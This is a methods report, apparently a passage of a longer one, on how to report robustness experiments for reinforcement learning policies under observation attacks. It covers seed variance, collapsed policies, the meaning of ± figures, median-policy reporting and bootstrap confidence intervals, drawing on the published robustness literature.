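# How to report robustness experiments with reinforcement learning policies: seeds, episodes and policies that fail

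## What a robustness experiment measures

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action, and gets back a number, the reward, that scores how well the action served the task. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. A robustness experiment corrupts what trained agents observe and records how much worse they do. Researchers run these experiments because real sensors make errors. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS reading and hits a wall because the reading is slightly off.

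A robustness experiment usually produces a table of average rewards with and without corruption. Those averages depend on the random seeds used in training, the number of test episodes, the forms of corruption tested, and how the experimenters handled policies that never learned the task.

### Policies, episodes and seeds

Training produces a policy. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, define a policy as a mapping from states to actions, or more exactly to a probability for each possible action. In the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network. An episode is one complete test run of the trained policy, for instance a simulated robot walking until it falls over or time runs out. The episode's score is the sum of its rewards. A policy's natural reward is its average episode score when nothing interferes.

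A method is a training algorithm together with its settings. The most common algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Running a method once produces one policy. Running it again usually produces a different one, because training uses random numbers to set the network's initial weights, choose which actions to explore, and select the batches of past experience it learns from. The training seed is the number that determines these random choices.

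Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, isolated the effect of the seed in a simulator built to be fully repeatable. They used PPO to train policies to make a flying robot hover, held everything except the seed fixed, and tested every policy on the same 20 episodes. Five runs with the same seed produced networks with identical parameters, each scoring 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7% of the mean.

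Hovering is a mild case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with the same settings and different seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five and averaged, the learning curves differed significantly in a t-test (p = 0.0016). A reader who didn't know how the runs were produced would have concluded that the groups came from two different methods. The evidence is limited because this is one of 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five (own calculation), and the test covers the whole of training rather than the finished policies. Still, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every paper it reviewed used five seeds or fewer, so groups of five were realistic.

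Results can vary widely between seeds because some training runs fail while most succeed. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, trained an agent to control simulated robots from images, with 40 seeds on each of five tasks. They chose the tasks with the highest relative variance in earlier results, so these tasks vary more than most. On the walking task, most runs learned well and looked similar, but several had made no progress after 500 episodes, and most of those made none in the next 500.

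The failures were consistent with a numerical fault. Large values inside the network pushed the actions to the ends of their permitted range, where the function that limits them is almost flat and the training signal nearly vanishes. All the runs seemed to begin in this state, and most escaped it. A combination of fixes, some of them aimed at this fault, cut the average standard deviation over 21 tasks by more than a factor of three. The starting network seemed to matter little, because scores were barely correlated between paired runs that shared initial weights and initial experience but no other randomness. The tasks also didn't depend on a few exact moves, since replacing some of a good policy's actions with random ones lowered its reward only gradually.

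The spread between seeds is often more than small variation around a typical policy. Most seeds can produce policies that work while a few produce policies that collapse, and a single average then describes neither group (own inference).

Episodes of one policy differ too, because starting positions and other details of the simulation vary. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of Atari agents, treats this variation within a single trained network separately from variation between seeds. Bjorck and colleagues found that, in their tasks, the error from testing on a limited number of episodes was small compared with the differences between runs. Rewards can still vary widely between episodes. One standard PPO agent that Zhang and colleagues tested on Humanoid, a simulated human body, had a natural reward of 5,271 with a standard deviation of 1,074 over 50 episodes.

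### Attacks within a budget

An attack on observations changes what the policy receives and leaves the world alone. If the true state is *s*, the attacker substitutes a false reading ν(*s*), the policy picks its action from ν(*s*), and the simulation moves on from *s*. Without some limit the problem would be trivial, so experimenters set a perturbation budget ε and require that

‖ν(*s*) − *s*‖ ≤ ε.

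Researchers usually measure the distance by the largest change to any single number in the observation. A budget of 0.075 then means that every reading may shift by up to 0.075 in the observation's units. Zhang and colleagues applied that budget to normalised readings in Hopper, a one-legged robot, and a budget of 1/255 to the pixels of Atari games. These budgets have no common scale, so readers can learn very little from a budget stated without its units.

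*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the goal of robustness as finding the policy that does best under the worst possible observations. Experimenters usually can't compute this worst case exactly for a neural network, so they try several attacks and record the attack reward, which is the average episode reward under each attack. The lowest attack reward is only an upper limit on the reward the policy would earn against a perfect attacker.

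The choice of attack can greatly affect how robust a policy appears. The standard PPO agent on Hopper had a natural reward of 3,168. Its reward was 2,915 under random noise, but 1,505 and 779 under two deliberate attacks with the same budget. Testing with random noise alone would have made this agent look robust.

This report refers repeatedly to seven attacks. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues introduced maximal action difference and Robust Sarsa. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the learned adversary. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) added the last three attacks in the table, for agents that must respect a safety limit.

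| Attack | What it aims at |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing in particular: a random reading within the budget |
| Maximal action difference (MAD) | The largest change in the policy's choice of action, whether or not the change does harm |
| Robust Sarsa | Actions with low expected future reward, as judged by an estimate fitted to the finished policy |
| Learned adversary | The lowest total reward over the episode, through an attacker that is itself trained by reinforcement learning |
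| Adaptive MAD (AMAD) | The same as MAD, but only in states where expected cost is high |
| Maximum cost (MC) | The most safety violations |
| Maximum reward (MR) | The most reward, which tempts a safe agent into unsafe behaviour |

The learned adversary has the strongest theoretical basis for approximating the worst case. Once the policy is fixed, finding the most harmful attacker is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. An optimal attacker exists in theory, but in practice a neural network has to approximate it, which is why the 2021 paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks. The learned adversary can still do much more damage than Robust Sarsa. On two running robots, Robust Sarsa made the agent stand still and collect a small positive reward, while the learned adversary made it run backwards and collect a large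 negative one.

### Safe agents and the cost limit

Some experiments keep a second score. Alongside reward, the simulation counts cost, the safety violations in an episode, such as leaving a permitted area or exceeding a speed limit. Training then has to solve a constrained problem. Writing *R*(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, *C*(π) for its expected cost and κ for the cost limit, the task is to

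maximise *R*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ κ.

A safe agent is a policy trained on this problem, and an unconstrained agent is one trained on reward alone. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, sets the limit at 25 and includes unconstrained PPO to show roughly how much reward is available to an agent that ignores safety. Unconstrained PPO stayed under the limit on a quarter of the easiest tasks and on none of the hardest.

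The limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it overall and still exceed it in single episodes, as Liu and colleagues point out. The numbers in the tables also differ slightly from the quantities in the problem definition. The theory usually gives later rewards and costs less weight, but Tomilin and colleagues estimate these weighted quantities with unweighted totals per episode, averaged over 128 episodes.

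The maximum reward attack tends to push a near-optimal safe agent into violating its constraint, because any policy that earns more than the best policy within the limit must break the limit. Liu and colleagues give the example of a simulated car rewarded for driving fast between two boundaries. Without an attack, their standard safe agent had a reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16. Under the maximum reward attack, its reward rose to 625 and its cost to 184, so an experiment that measured only reward would have recorded an improvement.

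Cost alone can also mislead, because a policy can keep it low by doing nothing. In the same experiments, cost arises only when the robot crosses a boundary, leaves its region or drives too fast, so a robot that stands still incurs none. One method trained on a simulated drone ended with an average reward of 0.3, against 346 for the standard safe agent, and a cost of exactly zero under every attack shown. This is a collapsed policy, meaning that its natural reward is so low that it does not perform the task. False observations also have little effect on collapsed policies. If a policy takes the same action whatever it observes, an attacker who can change only the observations cannot affect it, and the theoretical bound that Liu and colleagues derive for attacks reflects this.

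Whether a policy incurs cost by standing still depends on how the task defines cost. One task in the benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues has a spider-like robot walk with certain legs off the ground and adds cost for every time step in which one of those feet touches the floor. A robot resting on all its legs would incur cost for the whole episode (own inference).

The same problem arises without a safety limit if one measures robustness by how far reward falls. In the 2020 tests by Zhang and colleagues on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the standard PPO agent's reward fell from 4,620 to 914 under the strongest attack tested against it. The reward of an agent trained entirely under attack fell only from −113 to −114.5, because that agent was already failing without an attack.

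### How the data nest

Every number in a results table summarizes several levels of data. A method produces one policy per seed, each policy is tested against each attack, and each test runs for several episodes. The table below uses invented data to compare two methods with three seeds each. Its entries are episode rewards.

| Method | Seed | Policy | No attack, episode 1 | No attack, episode 2 | MAD, episode 1 | MAD, episode 2 |
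|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A1 | 98 | 102 | 68 | 72 |
| A | 2 | A2 | 89 | 91 | 57 | 63 |
| A | 3 | A3 | 94 | 96 | 66 | 64 |
| B | 1 | B1 | 117 | 123 | 88 | 92 |
| B | 2 | B2 | 112 | 108 | 79 | 81 |
| B | 3 | B3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Method B has six episodes under attack but only three policies. Its two episodes from B3 come from the same failed training run, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence that the method sometimes fails. More episodes from B3 would give a more precise estimate of how badly that policy performs, but not of how often B produces such a policy. For a claim about methods, the independent unit is the training seed, and the variance formula given later makes this precise. Liu and colleagues ran 50 episodes for each of 5 seeds, so each of their averages is taken over 250 episodes from five policies.

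The same policy faces every attack, so one can compare attacks policy by policy. Liu and colleagues kept both the trained networks and the environment seeds fixed for this reason when they compared attackers. Seeds do not pair policies across methods in this way. A1 and B1 have the same seed number but little else in common, since even two runs of one method from the same starting weights were nearly uncorrelated. A learned adversary adds another layer of randomness, because the attacker also comes from a training run with its own random draws (own inference).

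### Four choices in every report

Anyone who summarizes the results of a robustness experiment in one row of a table has to decide what to average and over what, which measure of spread to report, and which policies to leave out.

The quantity averaged may be natural reward, reward under one attack, reward under the best attack, or cost. In the invented table, method A has a higher mean reward under MAD than method B, 65 to 58. The ranking reverses if the report gives the reward of each method's median policy instead of the mean over all its policies, with B at 80 and A at 65.

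Spread is the easiest part of a published table to misread, because ± has no fixed meaning. In the hovering experiment by Haridevan and colleagues, it is the standard deviation across training runs. In the 2020 tables of Zhang and colleagues, it is the standard deviation over episodes, and in those of Liu and colleagues, it covers episodes and seeds together. Tomilin and colleagues draw error bars that show 95% confidence intervals across ten seeds. For method B under MAD, the number after the ± could be 47, the standard deviation across the three policies, or less than 3, the standard deviation across the two episodes of any one policy.

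The last choice is whether to exclude policies like B3. Excluding B3 raises method B's average under attack from 58 to 85, well above A's, so an exclusion rule alone can determine the ranking.

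## The case for a mean and standard deviation over all runs

The most common way to settle these four choices is to average the scores of every test episode from every policy and print the standard deviation of those scores after the ±. Liu and colleagues used this format in their 2022 study of safe agents, and their table shows why the format is popular and where it fails.

### The experiment behind the table

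Liu and colleagues trained three simulated robots (a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") on two tasks. In Run, the task described earlier, the robot must move fast between two boundaries. In Circle, the robot earns reward for following a circle that is too wide to fit inside the safe region. The cost limit was 5 throughout.

Liu and colleagues compared seven methods on each of the six pairs of robot and task. All seven build on PPO-Lagrangian, a variant of PPO that subtracts a penalty for cost and adjusts that penalty during training. PPOL-vanilla has no defence against attacks, and PPOL-random trains on randomly corrupted observations. Three SA-PPOL methods penalise the policy for behaving differently when an attacker alters the observation, and each uses a different attacker (MAD, MC or MR). The two ADV-PPOL methods, which Liu and colleagues proposed, gather their training experience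 under the MC or MR attack.

The main table gives each method's reward and cost without an attack and under AMAD, MC and MR. It has 336 entries from 210 policies (own calculation). Each entry is a mean ± standard deviation over 250 episodes, 50 from each of five policies.

### Why include every run

Reporting a mean and standard deviation over all runs prevents researchers from choosing runs after seeing their scores. Liu and colleagues exclude methods with very low natural reward when they highlight the safest ones, but they still report those methods' numbers. Bad runs also affect the reported mean and standard deviation. On Ant-Run, SA-PPOL(MC) has a natural reward of 383 ± 257, against 703 ± 4 for PPOL-vanilla, so a reader comparing the two would not consider SA-PPOL(MC) reliable.

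A mean over all runs also estimates the score to expect when someone trains once with a fresh seed and uses the resulting policy (own inference). Means are easy to work with because the difference between two means is the mean difference, which is not generally true of medians. Liu and colleagues define the effectiveness of an attack as the cost under attack minus the cost without it, so a reader can get that figure for any method by subtracting one reported mean from the other.

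A shared format should also make papers comparable, but differences in setup, such as episode length, limit this. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a new attack on policies that Liu and colleagues had released. Their undefended Car-Run policy earned a reward of 853 without an attack, while the 2022 table has 561 for the same method. Most of the gap comes from episode length, which was 300 steps in the 2026 paper and 200 in the 2022 one. The reward per step is about 2.8 in both (own calculation).

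The last argument is that adding seeds takes a lot of computing time. Using four processors per agent, Liu and colleagues needed from 4 hours (Car-Run) to 7 days (Ant-Circle) to train one policy. Five more seeds for all seven methods on Ant-Circle would have meant 35 more runs of up to a week each. Test episodes take far less time. Computing an MC or MR attack takes less than 10 milliseconds per step, so 50 attacked episodes of a Car-Run policy add under two minutes (own calculation). Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) likewise describe the seed counts in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, as a balance between computation and rigour. They used three seeds for single agents and five for teams of agents, where results vary more.

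This is a good reason to accept five seeds on Ant-Circle, but a much weaker one on Car-Run, where five more seeds for one method would have taken about 20 hours of computing.

### Three meanings of ±

The number after a ± can be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval, and these can be far apart. For example, *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) trained teams of four agents to reach their goals on a small grid, then fine-tuned the strongest policy with three seeds. Under the worst attack, the three resulting policies had success rates of 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%, which the paper reports as 77.5% ± 6.0%.

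The same three policies can be reported with ± 6.0, ± 3.5 or ± 15.0, depending on which measure of spread or uncertainty is used. The 6.0 is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual policies differ. Adding seeds improves the estimate of it but doesn't tend to shrink it. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent scores, here 6.0/√3 = 3.5. It measures how far the mean of three policies is likely to fall from the mean of very many, so it does shrink as seeds are added. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that captures the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. With only three scores, it extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the mean, which gives 77.5 ± 15.0, or 62.5% to 92.5% (own calculation, assuming roughly bell-shaped scores).

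None of these figures covers the whole training process, because all three runs began from the same saved policy. They leave out the differences that using a separate seed for each run would have produced before that policy was saved (own inference).

Ahmed's ± reflects variation from only the fine-tuning seed, whereas the ± in the table by Liu and colleagues is a pooled standard deviation, which combines two sources of variation. Its square is the variance between the policies' averages plus the average variance within each policy, and readers can't tell from the printed figure how much each contributes.

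### One unsafe policy or five

For example, the table lists the cost of SA-PPOL(MR) on Car-Run under the MC attack as 25.72 ± 51.51. It doesn't give results for individual seeds, so we constructed the three sets of 250 episodes below to show what could have produced this entry. In each set, a fifth of the episodes have a cost of 128.6 and the rest have a cost of zero.

| Possible pattern | Average cost of each policy | Mean | Standard deviation | Policies within the limit of 5 |
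|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy fails in every episode | 128.6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25.72 | 51.44 | 4 of 5 |
| Two policies fail in half their episodes | 64.3, 64.3, 0, 0, 0 | 25.72 | 51.44 | 3 of 5 |
| Every policy fails in one episode of five | 25.72 for all five | 25.72 | 51.44 | 0 of 5 |

The gap between 51.44 and 51.51 would close if the costly episodes differed slightly from one another. All of the variance is between policies in the first row and within policies in the last.

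If one policy in five is bad, a developer can test each policy under attack before using it and throw the bad one away. If every policy fails now and then, there is no good policy to keep, so the method itself has to change. A reader of the table can't tell which is the case.

The uncertainty of the mean also depends on the pattern. Treating the 250 episodes as independent gives a standard error of 3.3 and a 95% interval from about 19 to 32. But if the first row is right, the evidence consists of five policies, one of which failed, so the standard error is 25.7 and the usual formula gives an interval from −46 to 97 (own calculation).

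Another result points towards the first row. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues average each method's cost over all their test conditions, and this method's result is 8.34 ± 16.69. Its cost was appreciable only under the MC and MR attacks. If they averaged episode by episode, a standard deviation as large as 16.69 requires the costs under the two attacks to be almost perfectly correlated. If each attack had broken a different policy, the standard deviation would have been about 10 (own calculation). So the same episodes probably went wrong under both attacks. The simplest explanation is a single bad policy, but certain starting positions could also have made the same episodes fail under both attacks in several policies.

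The ambiguity also affects entries that look safe. SA-PPOL(MC) has a cost of 3.28 ± 5.73 on Car-Run under the MC attack, which is below the limit of 5. That entry could come from two policies that average 8.2 and three that average zero, in which case two of the five would exceed the limit (own calculation). The limit applies to each policy separately, so an average across policies can't show that all of them stay within it.

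### Why ± suits costs badly

Readers who see a mean and a standard deviation tend to picture a bell curve, with about two-thirds of the scores within one standard deviation of the mean. For the SA-PPOL(MR) entry, that range runs from −25.8 to 77.2, even though costs can't be negative. If the first row of the table above is right, 200 episodes had zero cost and 50 had a cost of around 128.6, so no episode was near the mean of 25.72.

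Of the 84 costs that Liu and colleagues report under the MC and MR attacks, 33 have a standard deviation larger than the mean, so the range extends below zero. For the two ADV-PPOL methods, the count is 20 out of 24 (own count). This happens because an agent that is usually safe produces many zeros and a few large costs, and such skewed numbers have a large standard deviation relative to their mean. The format works much better for agents that are always unsafe. PPOL-vanilla's cost of 184.04 ± 0.67 on Car-Run describes its behaviour well, because every policy violates the constraints throughout almost every episode. The ± is therefore least informative for the methods that are most important to assess in a safety study (own inference).

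A careful reader can still extract something. For scores that can't be negative, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the share of scores above zero is at least

*m*² / (*m*² + *s*²).

By this calculation, about 20% of SA-PPOL(MR)'s episodes involved violations, which matches the share that one policy in five would contribute. For plain SA-PPOL, whose cost in the same test was 13.77 ± 13.06, the figure is 53%. Plain SA-PPOL ranks ahead because its mean cost is lower, but more than half of its episodes involved violations, while SA-PPOL(MR) may have had four policies with none (own calculation). A user who can test policies before choosing one might well prefer SA-PPOL(MR).

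The mean becomes unreliable when a failure can end an episode early. When Fan and colleagues raised the attack budget from 0.01 to 0.20 for a drone on the Circle task, violations per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The episodes became so short that the total cost per episode fell at the larger budgets, even though the attack did more harm. They recommend reporting the violation rate and the termination rate alongside the mean cost.

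### Current practice

Robustness papers from 2025 and 2026 still report means and standard deviations, usually from few training runs. The papers differ a good deal in what they include in these numbers.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fine-tunes a policy for the running robot HalfCheetah with three seeds. It averages results over 20 episodes per checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training), and its plots average over the last five checkpoints. A point on such a curve can therefore average 300 episodes (own calculation), but those episodes come from only three training runs.

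Fan and colleagues ran 50 episodes per test in their main simulations, with one policy for each environment. Their charts show one standard deviation, which here reflects only the variation between episodes of a single policy. For tests on a physical robot, they drew error bars of one standard error instead. Their own attack had 19 test drives, so its bar is about a quarter as long as a standard deviation bar would be (own calculation).

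*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) also reports average rewards with standard deviations over 20 episodes. In each setting, all 20 episodes use the policy trained with the median seed, so the standard deviation again leaves out the variation between seeds.

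## The case for reporting the median policy of many runs

In their 2020 and 2021 papers, Zhang and colleagues established the custom in robustness research of training a method many times and reporting the median policy. The published result comes from one network, but a fixed rule selects that network from a known number of runs. Outlier runs affect this result much less than they affect a mean, but it also reveals less about the other runs than a mean does.

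### Eleven, fifteen and twenty-one runs

The 2020 paper introduced SA-PPO, a defence that trains PPO with the same kind of penalty as the SA-PPOL methods described earlier. Because PPO results vary widely between runs, Zhang and colleagues trained both PPO and SA-PPO at least 15 times on each of three simulated robots and attacked every policy. Their box plots show the median, the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the lowest and highest values across the policies. The main PPO table still shows one policy per method, and its caption gives no rule for choosing it.

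Zhang and colleagues used the median rule with another algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), whose policies choose one definite action in each state. They trained each version of DDPG 11 times on each of five tasks. They scored every policy by its average reward under whichever of five attacks lowered that reward most, and reported the policy with the median score in their table. They also drew box plots of all 11 policies for plain DDPG and the defended version.

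In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each of seven methods on four robots, or 588 policies in total (own calculation), not counting extra ones for tuning. They ranked the policies in each set of 21 by their lowest reward under four attacks: random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa and an older attack guided by the agent's learned value estimates. They then tested only the median policy from each set against the learned adversary, which takes far more computation to run.

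Both papers justify the median by the high variance of reinforcement learning. The 2020 paper also uses it to show that the defence works consistently and that good runs weren't cherry-picked. The 2021 paper gives reproducibility as the aim. The median suits that aim because someone who repeats an experiment once is more likely to land near the middle run than near the best one (own inference).

### What the middle run protects against

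A single unusually bad or good run can't move the median far. In the invented data, method B has a median of 80 and a mean of 58 under attack. If its collapsed policy had earned −5,000 instead of 4, the mean would have dropped to −1,610 and the median would still have been 80. With 21 runs, the median run is a failure only if at least 11 runs fail.

Reporting the median run also removes most of the incentive to keep training until something works. On average, the best of *n* runs beats *n*/(*n* + 1) of the policies the method can produce, which is 83% with 5 runs and 95% with 21. Buying more computing time therefore improves the results of a team that reports its best run, but only makes the median a more precise estimate of the same quantity. A team can still improve its median by hiding bad runs, but only gradually. Dropping the worst four of 21 moves the median from the 11th-worst run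 to the 13th-worst (own calculation).

Zhang and colleagues also used medians for tuning. To set the strength of SA-PPO's penalty, they trained 21 policies for each candidate value and kept the value whose median policy did best under attack. If the same 21 policies then supply the published result, that result will still tend to be slightly too high. Suppose six candidate values are equally good and rewards follow a bell curve. The best of the six medians will be too high by about a third of a standard deviation on average, while the best of all 126 runs would be too high by about 2.6 standard deviations (own calculation). Training 21 new policies with the chosen value would remove the bias.

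The median policy is also a real policy that others can download and test against later attacks. This isn't possible for a score of 58 for method B, because none of its policies earns that score. Zhang and colleagues released trained agents with their 2020 code, and Fan and colleagues could try their 2026 attack on the policies of Liu and colleagues because those had been released too. An odd number of runs helps, because with an even number the median falls between two policies.

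A saved policy also lets readers check strange entries. In the 2020 DDPG table, plain DDPG and a version trained with attacks on half its steps have the same natural reward and the same standard deviation on all five tasks. Separate training runs would almost never produce that, so a copying error is likely. Anyone with the policies could find out by running 50 episodes of each (own inference).

### What happened to the other runs

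The ± beside a median policy's reward is easy to misread as the spread across policies. In the 2021 table, plain PPO on Hopper has a reward of 636 ± 9 under the best attack, but the 9 is calculated from the median policy alone, not the other 20. The box plots in the 2020 paper are also easy to misread, because some show the spread over at least 15 policies and others, which look much the same, show the spread over 50 episodes of one policy.

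Comparing the two papers gives a rough idea of how much this ± leaves out. Each includes a plain PPO policy for Walker2d, trained with the same settings and attacked by MAD with a budget of 0.05. The 2020 policy scored 4,469 ± 716 and the 2021 policy scored 2,869 ± 1,271. Episode sampling alone would give the difference between them a standard error of about 206. The actual difference is 1,600, nearly eight times that (own calculation). Unless the attack changed between the papers, most of the gap comes from the policies.

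Natural reward raises a different problem, because the policy in the table was chosen by its reward under attack. The five invented policies below are ordered by attack reward.

| Policy | Natural reward | Attack reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 400 |
| 2 | 4,800 | 700 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 900 |
| 4 | 4,900 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 4,700 | 1,500 |

The rule selects policy 3, so the table shows a natural reward of 2,000, although the median natural reward is 4,800 and four of the five policies perform the task well. Something like this may have happened in the 2021 table. On Walker2d, plain PPO has a natural reward of 4,472, and a version of PPO with a memory of earlier observations has 2,785. Readers can't tell whether memory made walking harder to learn or whether the policy with the median reward under attack happened to walk poorly even without an attack. The box plots of 2020 avoid this problem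 by showing natural and attack rewards separately, each with its own median.

A median can hide collapsed policies. With 21 runs, up to ten can collapse and the table will still show a working policy. If each run of a method has a 40% chance of collapsing, the median policy of 21 still works 83% of the time (own calculation), and the method's row then looks just like that of a method that never fails. The 2020 box plots would show such failures, because their lines extend to the worst policy.

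For safety costs, the median can show that every policy is somewhat unsafe, which the pooled mean can't do. Three patterns could lie behind SA-PPOL(MR)'s mean cost of 25.72. The median policy's cost would be 0 if one or two of the five policies were bad, and 25.72 if all five failed now and then. But the median has the same weakness here, since it is 0 even for a method that produces an unsafe policy two times in five (own calculation).

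Another weakness of the 2021 procedure is that it ranked the policies without the strongest attack in the table, the learned adversary. On HalfCheetah, the middle policy earned 489 for plain PPO and 2,899 for PPO with memory under the worst of the four ranking attacks. The learned adversary cut these rewards to −660 and −886, reversing the order. If a stronger attack can reorder two methods, it can presumably reorder the 21 policies of one method, so the selected policy may not be the median under the learned adversary (own inference).

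### How precisely a few runs locate the median

The median of 21 policies is only an estimate of the median over all the seeds a method might have used. A confidence interval for that true median requires independent runs but no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it suits results that mix working and collapsed policies.

Call the true median *m*. Each run has an even chance of falling below *m*, so the number of runs below it behaves like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a fair coin. Now sort the results and take the interval from the *j*-th lowest to the *j*-th highest. This interval misses *m* only if fewer than *j* results fall below *m* or fewer than *j* fall above it. The probability that the interval contains *m* is therefore

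1 − 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *j* − 1)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *n*. With five runs, the interval from lowest to highest misses *m* only if all five land on the same side, so the probability is 1 − 2/32, or 93.75%. The other values in the table come from the same formula (own calculation).

| Runs | Interval | Probability of containing the true median | Next narrower interval | Its probability |
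|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lowest to highest | 75% | None | – |
| 5 | Lowest to highest | 93.75% | 2nd to 4th | 62.5% |
| 11 | 2nd to 10th | 98.8% | 3rd to 9th | 93.5% |
| 15 | 4th to 12th | 96.5% | 5th to 11th | 88.2% |
| 21 | 6th to 16th | 97.3% | 7th to 15th | 92.2% |

A 95% confidence interval for the median needs at least six runs. With six, the range from the worst policy to the best is a 96.9% interval, while with five it falls just short of 95%. Ahmed's three fine-tuned policies had success rates from 72.5% to 84.2%, and that range is only a 75% interval for the median.

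In a box plot of 21 policies, the box is also a good confidence interval for the true median. Under the most common definition of quartiles, it runs from the 6th lowest value to the 16th and contains the true median with a probability of 97.3%. With 11 policies, the edges of the box fall between the 3rd and 4th values and between the 8th and 9th, so the probability is between 77% and 93% (own calculation).

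Zhang and colleagues could have reported such an interval for every DDPG result under attack in 2020, since all 11 policies faced the same attacks. This would have added two numbers to each entry, the 2nd and 10th values. The best-attack results of 2021 that came from the learned adversary allow no such interval, because that adversary attacked only one of the 21 policies (own inference).

If no runs collapse and rewards are normally distributed, the median needs about 57% more runs than the mean to reach the same precision (a standard large-sample result). But the median can easily be the more precise of the two when a few runs collapse and the rest agree closely.

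### Fewer runs since 2021

Later experiments have mostly trained fewer policies. Liu and colleagues used five per method in 2022, and Gu and colleagues used three or five in 2025. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) still tested the policy from the median seed.

Computing time explains part of the decline. The 2021 paper's robots needed only small networks, with 64 units per layer, but a defended Atari agent in the 2020 paper took 40 to 50 hours to train on one graphics card. Training 21 of these agents for a single game would have taken five to six weeks on that card (own calculation).

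In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained six defences, including the SA-PPO penalty, with three seeds each. They ran 1,000 episodes per attack and reported the interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the scores) with a standard deviation. They used their computing time on attacks rather than on more seeds, with more than 2,000 learned attackers for each agent.

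Some of Andam and colleagues' results differ sharply from the 2021 paper's. On Walker2d, with a budget of 0.05 in both papers, the policy with the SA-PPO penalty earned 3,808 ± 138 under Robust Sarsa in 2021 but 803 ± 1,691 in 2026. Andam and colleagues tried 432 versions of the attack, compared with 30 in the 2021 paper, and they also rewrote the code and used a newer version of the simulator. Any of these changes, or the seeds, could account for the gap. All 21 of the 2021 policies had faced Robust Sarsa, so if the paper had printed the 6th- and 16th-ranked results as well as the middle policy's, readers could have checked whether 803 was already unusual for the method in 2021 (own inference).

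## The case for intervals and whole distributions

A table that reports only one policy's result, or only the mean over all policies, doesn't show how results varied across runs. Some researchers want to report a more stable average, with an interval showing how much it might change if someone repeated the experiment with new seeds. Others want to show the spread of results across individual policies, including the worst ones. The two views mostly agree, but they lead to different descriptions of a method that occasionally produces a collapsed policy.

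### A stable average with an interval

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argued for reporting intervals in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They focused on benchmarks with many tasks, such as collections of Atari games. Researchers typically train three to ten policies per task on these benchmarks, then compare methods by a single number after rescaling the scores to make the tasks comparable. For instance, they may rescale scores so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1.

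Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) as the single summary number. It is the mean of the middle half of the scores, pooled from all runs and tasks. A plain mean can depend mostly on a few tasks with enormous scores. Two of the algorithms they examined scored more than 50 times the human level on one game. The median across tasks would stay the same if the scores on nearly half the tasks fell to zero, whereas the IQM would drop sharply. The IQM also varies less than the median from one set of runs to the next.

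The interval comes from the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary if the experiment were repeated by repeatedly resampling the scores already collected. For *M* tasks with *N* runs each, it works as follows.

1. For each task separately, draw *N* runs at random from that task's *N* runs, putting each one back after drawing it. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
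2. Calculate the IQM of the *M* × *N* drawn scores.
3. Repeat both steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions.
4. Sort the resulting IQMs and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

The bootstrap is "stratified" because step 1 treats each task separately, so every task keeps its weight. Robustness data also have many episodes per policy, and the section on seeds and episodes covers resampling both.

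Agarwal and colleagues checked these intervals against 200 runs per game of one algorithm. With ten runs per game, the intervals for the IQM over 26 games contained the true value about as often as they should. With three runs, they were too narrow. Bootstrap intervals for the mean score on a single game were much less reliable, and for many games they contained the true value less than 95% of the time even with 30 runs.

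That last result is the relevant one for most robustness tables because they list each robot under each attack separately. An interval over 26 games with ten runs each uses 260 scores, while an interval for one entry in the table by Liu and colleagues would use five policies (own calculation).

### One hundred runs per game

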